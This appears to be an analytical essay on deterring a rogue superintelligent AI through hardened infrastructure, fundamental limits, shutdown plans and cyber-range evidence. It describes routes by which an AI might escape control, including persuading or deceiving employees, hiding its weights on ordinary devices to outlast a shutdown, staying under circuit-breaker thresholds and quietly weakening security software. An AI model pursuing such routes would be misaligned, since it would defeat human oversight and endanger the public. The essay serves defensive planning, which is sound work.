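The strength of some obstacles depends very little on how clever the attacker is. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published two papers about using such obstacles for security. The earlier one, Geist and Moon's *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, looks for fundamental limits on an AI's capabilities, according to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* then considers whether safeguards built on those limits could withstand a superintelligence.

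The proposed limits come from computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires), information theory (how much anyone can learn from a signal) and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. In the main example, Alice wants to send Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob move them offline. As AIvan becomes more capable, they shield their equipment against radio leaks and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad.

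A one-time pad combines each character of a message with a random character from a key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, a rogue AI that intercepts the encrypted text cannot rule out any message of the same length. Even a billion times more computing power would not help, because the encrypted text doesn't contain enough information to identify the message.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that perfect defence is possible. They expect each layer to make the attacker use more time, computing power or energy, and to give people a better chance of noticing the attack.

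An AI that can't break the mathematics behind the cryptography may try to persuade somebody to help it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion may not work and could expose the AI. They also think defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by dividing a secret key among them.

Requiring several employees to approve an action helps less if the AI can approach more people than it needs to persuade, or can fool them all at once. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one employee. If it has to persuade three particular employees separately, its chance is only 2.7 per cent. But a company has to keep working when somebody is ill, so it might let any three of five employees approve the action. If the AI can approach all five, its chance rises to about 16 per cent. If the employees would either all believe or all reject one forged order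 from the chief executive, its chance is back to 30 per cent.

There is little evidence about how likely each person would be to be persuaded. In the early 2000s, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a handful of text conversations and persuaded some but not all of his volunteer gatekeepers to let him out. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but it might also have to get past several trained people who could consult each other.

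### Ideal limits and real installations

A limit protects a target only if a successful attack would have to exceed it. The speed of light doesn't protect a house, because a burglar doesn't need to exceed it. Even the one-time pad protects a message only in transit. AIvan could read it on Alice's screen before she encrypts it. In the 1940s, Soviet officials reused pages from their pads, which allowed American codebreakers to read some of their messages.

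The same gap between the ideal and the real installation appears with other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it rules out if it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Working out a message from the intercepted text | Stealing the key or reading the message at either end |
| Ordinary encryption | Finding the key by trying every possibility | A mathematical shortcut, a software flaw or a stolen key |
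| No internet connection | Direct attacks over the internet | Infected memory sticks, suppliers and staff |
| Slow outgoing connection | Copying out very large files quickly | Short messages and commands |
| Mechanical limit on a pump | Dangerous doses ordered through software | A technician who removes the limit |

Human attackers have already got past several of these safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, reached centrifuges that had no internet connection. We therefore can't safely assume that existing precautions are enough against a superintelligence. The connection that would take 93 days to copy out a model could send a 100-character message in less than a thousandth of a second. Its low speed protects the weights fairly well, but wouldn't stop an AI from sending instructions to an accomplice.

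Computational complexity offers less protection than it may seem to. According to *10 quick takes about AGI*, complexity results mainly concern methods that solve every case of a problem exactly. An attacker may need to solve only one case, or need only a rough answer. Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that arguments from complexity ignore extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

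Encryption is one of the better uses of computational complexity, because its designers look for problems that seem hard even in randomly chosen cases. Trying every 256-bit key at 10^30 keys a second would take more than 10^39 years, though an attacker might still find a shortcut.

Physics also limits how well an AI can predict the future, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some uncertainty would remain however intelligent the AI was. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits a superintelligence but argues that this wouldn't stop it from taking over. It gives the example of a pinball whose position becomes about five times more uncertain with each collision. Measuring the ball's starting position a million times more precisely would let the AI predict only eight or nine more collisions, but an AI that wanted the ball in a particular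 hole could tilt the table instead.

Randomness can still help defenders modestly. If a bank uses a physical source of randomness to choose which transfers a second clerk will check, an AI can't predict the choice. It could still learn the choice once it has been made, or corrupt the list the clerk receives.

On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* objects more generally that the physical limits on intelligence lie far above the human level, and that being much better than humans in one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage. Fundamental limits are therefore reassuring only where defenders have found one that the attack would have to exceed. Such a limit can protect a file or a machine, but physics doesn't protect society as a whole in the same way.

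Defenders also face limits, because no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will do harm. A perfect scanner is therefore impossible, but a company can restrict its computers to a short list of programs that it has checked in other ways.

### The size of the job

Protecting one secret is a much smaller job than protecting a country. An AI that wanted to coerce people might look for a way to set off a nuclear weapon, release a pathogen, poison a water supply or take control of self-driving cars. If killing one per cent of the population would frighten the rest into submission, the AI would need only one way to kill that many people.

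Governments would have to protect a vast amount of equipment, some of it old and much of it in other countries, and keep testing it. The work might take years, and many officials may not think the danger is serious enough to pay for it. Hardening existing equipment would also not block an attack with a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

These objections are strong against the claim that hardening can make takeover by any superintelligence impossible, but weaker against the claim that it can deter a less capable system. An AI that can't invent new weapons has fewer routes to takeover, and closing any one of them might leave it with none above its threshold. It therefore makes sense to start with the easiest and most dangerous routes, as long as nobody treats the first few repairs as a solution.

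Gruetzemacher tries to make the job manageable by asking what must stay true for humans to be able to regain control. He suggests, for example, that autonomous robots should stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renews their authorisation, with the check built into their hardware. He would also give large power systems a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a computer network, require two people to restart them, and monitor equipment that could make pathogens.

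Electricity and robots are promising bottlenecks, because an AI that wanted to run the world without people would probably need both. Hardening them would do less to stop an AI that could get people to work for it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that experts would have to develop a much longer and more detailed list, that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work, and that many measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide.

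RAND exercises give some support for hardening infrastructure early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants, who had to respond to a rogue AI, made stronger infrastructure one of their three priorities for the period before a crisis. Their judgement is useful for planning a defence, but the exercises did not test whether stronger infrastructure would deter an AI.

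### Resilience as a deterrent

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would deter a rogue AI by making a takeover harder to plan. The authorisation check he proposes for robots is mostly passive, because the robots stop if people do nothing, but the shutdown switch he proposes for power stations has no effect until somebody decides to use it.

His plan for containing a rogue AI relies heavily on such decisions. Authorities would first monitor and isolate particular systems. If that failed, they would cut off networks and computing power. As a last resort, they would shut down power and production, despite the catastrophic harm to people who depend on them. These measures count as denial because they are meant to make the takeover fail. But governments would still have to detect the takeover, confirm it and decide to act, so the plan shares some of the weaknesses of punishment.

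Gruetzemacher recognises that leaders might hesitate to order a shutdown, so he proposes food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power. These would reduce the harm from a shutdown and so make the threat of one more credible. Suppose an AI will succeed unless governments shut down the power grid. It estimates that they have an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time, and that a shutdown would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. If it also estimates only a 25 per cent chance that leaders would go through with the shutdown, it would put its own chance of success at 82 per cent. If better preparations raise that 25 per cent to 75 per cent, its estimated chance of success falls to 46 per cent. This is a big improvement, but it won't deter an AI that acts whenever it estimates its chance of success at more than 20 per cent.

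A shutdown might not work well either. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that disrupting the internet could make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and coordinate, but would severely disrupt society and probably wouldn't be fully effective, because the network is widely distributed. He is also doubtful about existing technical tools for fighting an AI that has already spread worldwide.

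An AI could prepare for a shutdown too. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, it splits its weights among ordinary people's devices and leaves behind a program that monitors the news and restarts it once the emergency is over. The AI would then return with what it had learnt from the first attempt. An AI that expected to survive this way would lose less by failing, so its attack threshold would be lower.

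Automatic circuit-breakers work without anyone having to make a decision during the crisis. Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, and nuclear reactors can shut themselves down. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers mainly for accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow. He thinks they are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on a large scale, since a false alarm could be disastrous. A rogue AI that knew a circuit-breaker's threshold could try to stay just below it.

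Gruetzemacher also expects greater uncertainty to deter an AI, but it does so only if it lowers the AI's estimate of its chance of success. An AI that is sure its chance is 15 per cent and one that thinks its chance is equally likely to be 5 or 25 per cent both expect to succeed 15 per cent of the time. If each needs at least a 20 per cent chance to attack and must decide now, neither will attack. But if the uncertain AI can wait, its uncertainty can encourage it to probe the defences first, because it may find that its chance is really 25 per cent and attack.

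Forcing an AI to rely on persuasion replaces a method that was almost certain to work with one that might fail. This deters the AI only if persuasion is unlikely enough to succeed, which uncertainty about the outcome doesn't guarantee.

### What AI attackers could do in 2026

AISI also tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, a model must get through a corporate network and steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack that includes finding flaws, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. Models get standard hacking tools and may process up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text they read and write).

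AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results, gives 20 hours as the estimated time for a human to complete the attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In an early count, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

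At that point, no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. A newer version of Mythos soon completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead across the ranges.

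The simulated networks were easier targets than a well-defended company because they had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alerts. The results show that AI models can carry out long attacks on their own, but a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts on these networks could succeed much less often when defenders are watching for it. AISI is building harder tests that include active defences.

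The security company Irregular tested a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any "fully hardened targets". This is encouraging evidence that strong defences could still stop a leading model in the autumn of 2026, but not that they would deter one, since the model's task was to attack.

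It also does not show how many real organisations have defences as good as those of Irregular's hardest targets. A rogue AI looking for money or computing power could attack those with weaker defences.

### Why deterrence can wear off

A defence that deters one model may fail to deter its successor, even if the defence is no weaker. Improvements in skill make an especially large difference in long attacks. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally difficult, a model that completed 30 per cent of attempts would have about a 96 per cent chance of success at each step. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would let it complete about 72 per cent of attempts.

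The calculation is only a rough guide, since some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry a step. By the same calculation, if better security lowered the chance of success at each step to 90 per cent, the model would complete only about 3 per cent of attempts. Small obstacles throughout a network can therefore add a lot of protection, as long as the attacker has no way round most of them.

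Deterrence may also wear off without much warning. Suppose the current model has a 2 per cent chance of successfully attacking a target, each new model has twice the chance of the previous one, and any model will attack if its chance is at least 20 per cent. The next three models, with chances of 4, 8 and 16 per cent, will leave the target alone. The fourth, with a 32 per cent chance, will attack. A defender who judged the target's security by the number of attempts would have seen none until then.

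An existing model can also become more dangerous if it gets more computing power. AppSec Adventures notes that performance on the ranges improves as models get larger budgets. A defence that deters an AI with one rented server may not deter the same AI after it has stolen a thousand servers.

Some defences should last longer than others. A smarter model can't push more data through a slow connection, although a model a tenth the size could be transferred out in about nine days instead of 93. Detection may also hold up better than defences that block access. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, despite a sharp overall increase in cyber capability. If that pattern continued, detection would lose its value more slowly than other defences, but two models from the same developer are very little evidence.

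Defenders can use new models to look for weaknesses. The Decoder reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind the leading closed models on the cyber ranges. A company with early access to a leading model could use that time to repair its systems before an equally capable open model became available. It would have no such head start against the leading model itself, so to deter that model, its developer would have to improve the defences before giving it the chance to attack.

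Even that might not be enough, because a successor can also have a lower threshold. It might have different goals, or see less value in continuing to work for humans. Developers who test only whether a new model can beat their defences could miss this change.

### Pushing an AI towards other methods

Hardening can also change how an AI attacks. Better network security might lead a rogue AI to rely more on persuading people or hiding what it is doing, much as Cold War missile defences led to a wider range of weapons.

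A human group that changes methods because a target has been hardened has to learn the new method, and may become more dangerous as a result. This is probably less of a concern with AI, because developers already train general-purpose models in many skills that customers want. Hardening would mostly affect which of those skills a rogue AI used, although an AI that could improve itself might also develop new ones.

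The change can still help the defender if the remaining methods are slower, more expensive or easier to notice. Suppose an AI values success at 100 and its present position at 20. It has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a server, and nobody will notice if it fails, so it has nothing to lose by trying. The defenders then close that route, and the best one left is to persuade an employee, which has a 10 per cent chance of success. If it fails, there is a 50 per cent chance that the employee reports it and the defenders remove it, leaving it with nothing.

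The defenders have replaced a silent method with a risky one that has a one in ten chance of success. The AI's threshold for this route is about 11 per cent, so it refrains. It would refrain even if it could try again after each unreported failure, because the whole series of attempts would be worth only about 18 to it.

Delay can help even if the AI attacks. An attack that takes weeks gives people time to notice strange messages, repair a flaw or disconnect a machine. For the same reason, making an attack impossible without a human accomplice may be worthwhile even if some people would agree to help.

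Diversion helps much less if it leads the AI to prepare quietly instead, for instance by gradually weakening security software once it has access. To prevent this, a company would have to keep intruders out, restrict what its own AI systems can change, and have people or separate tools check those changes.
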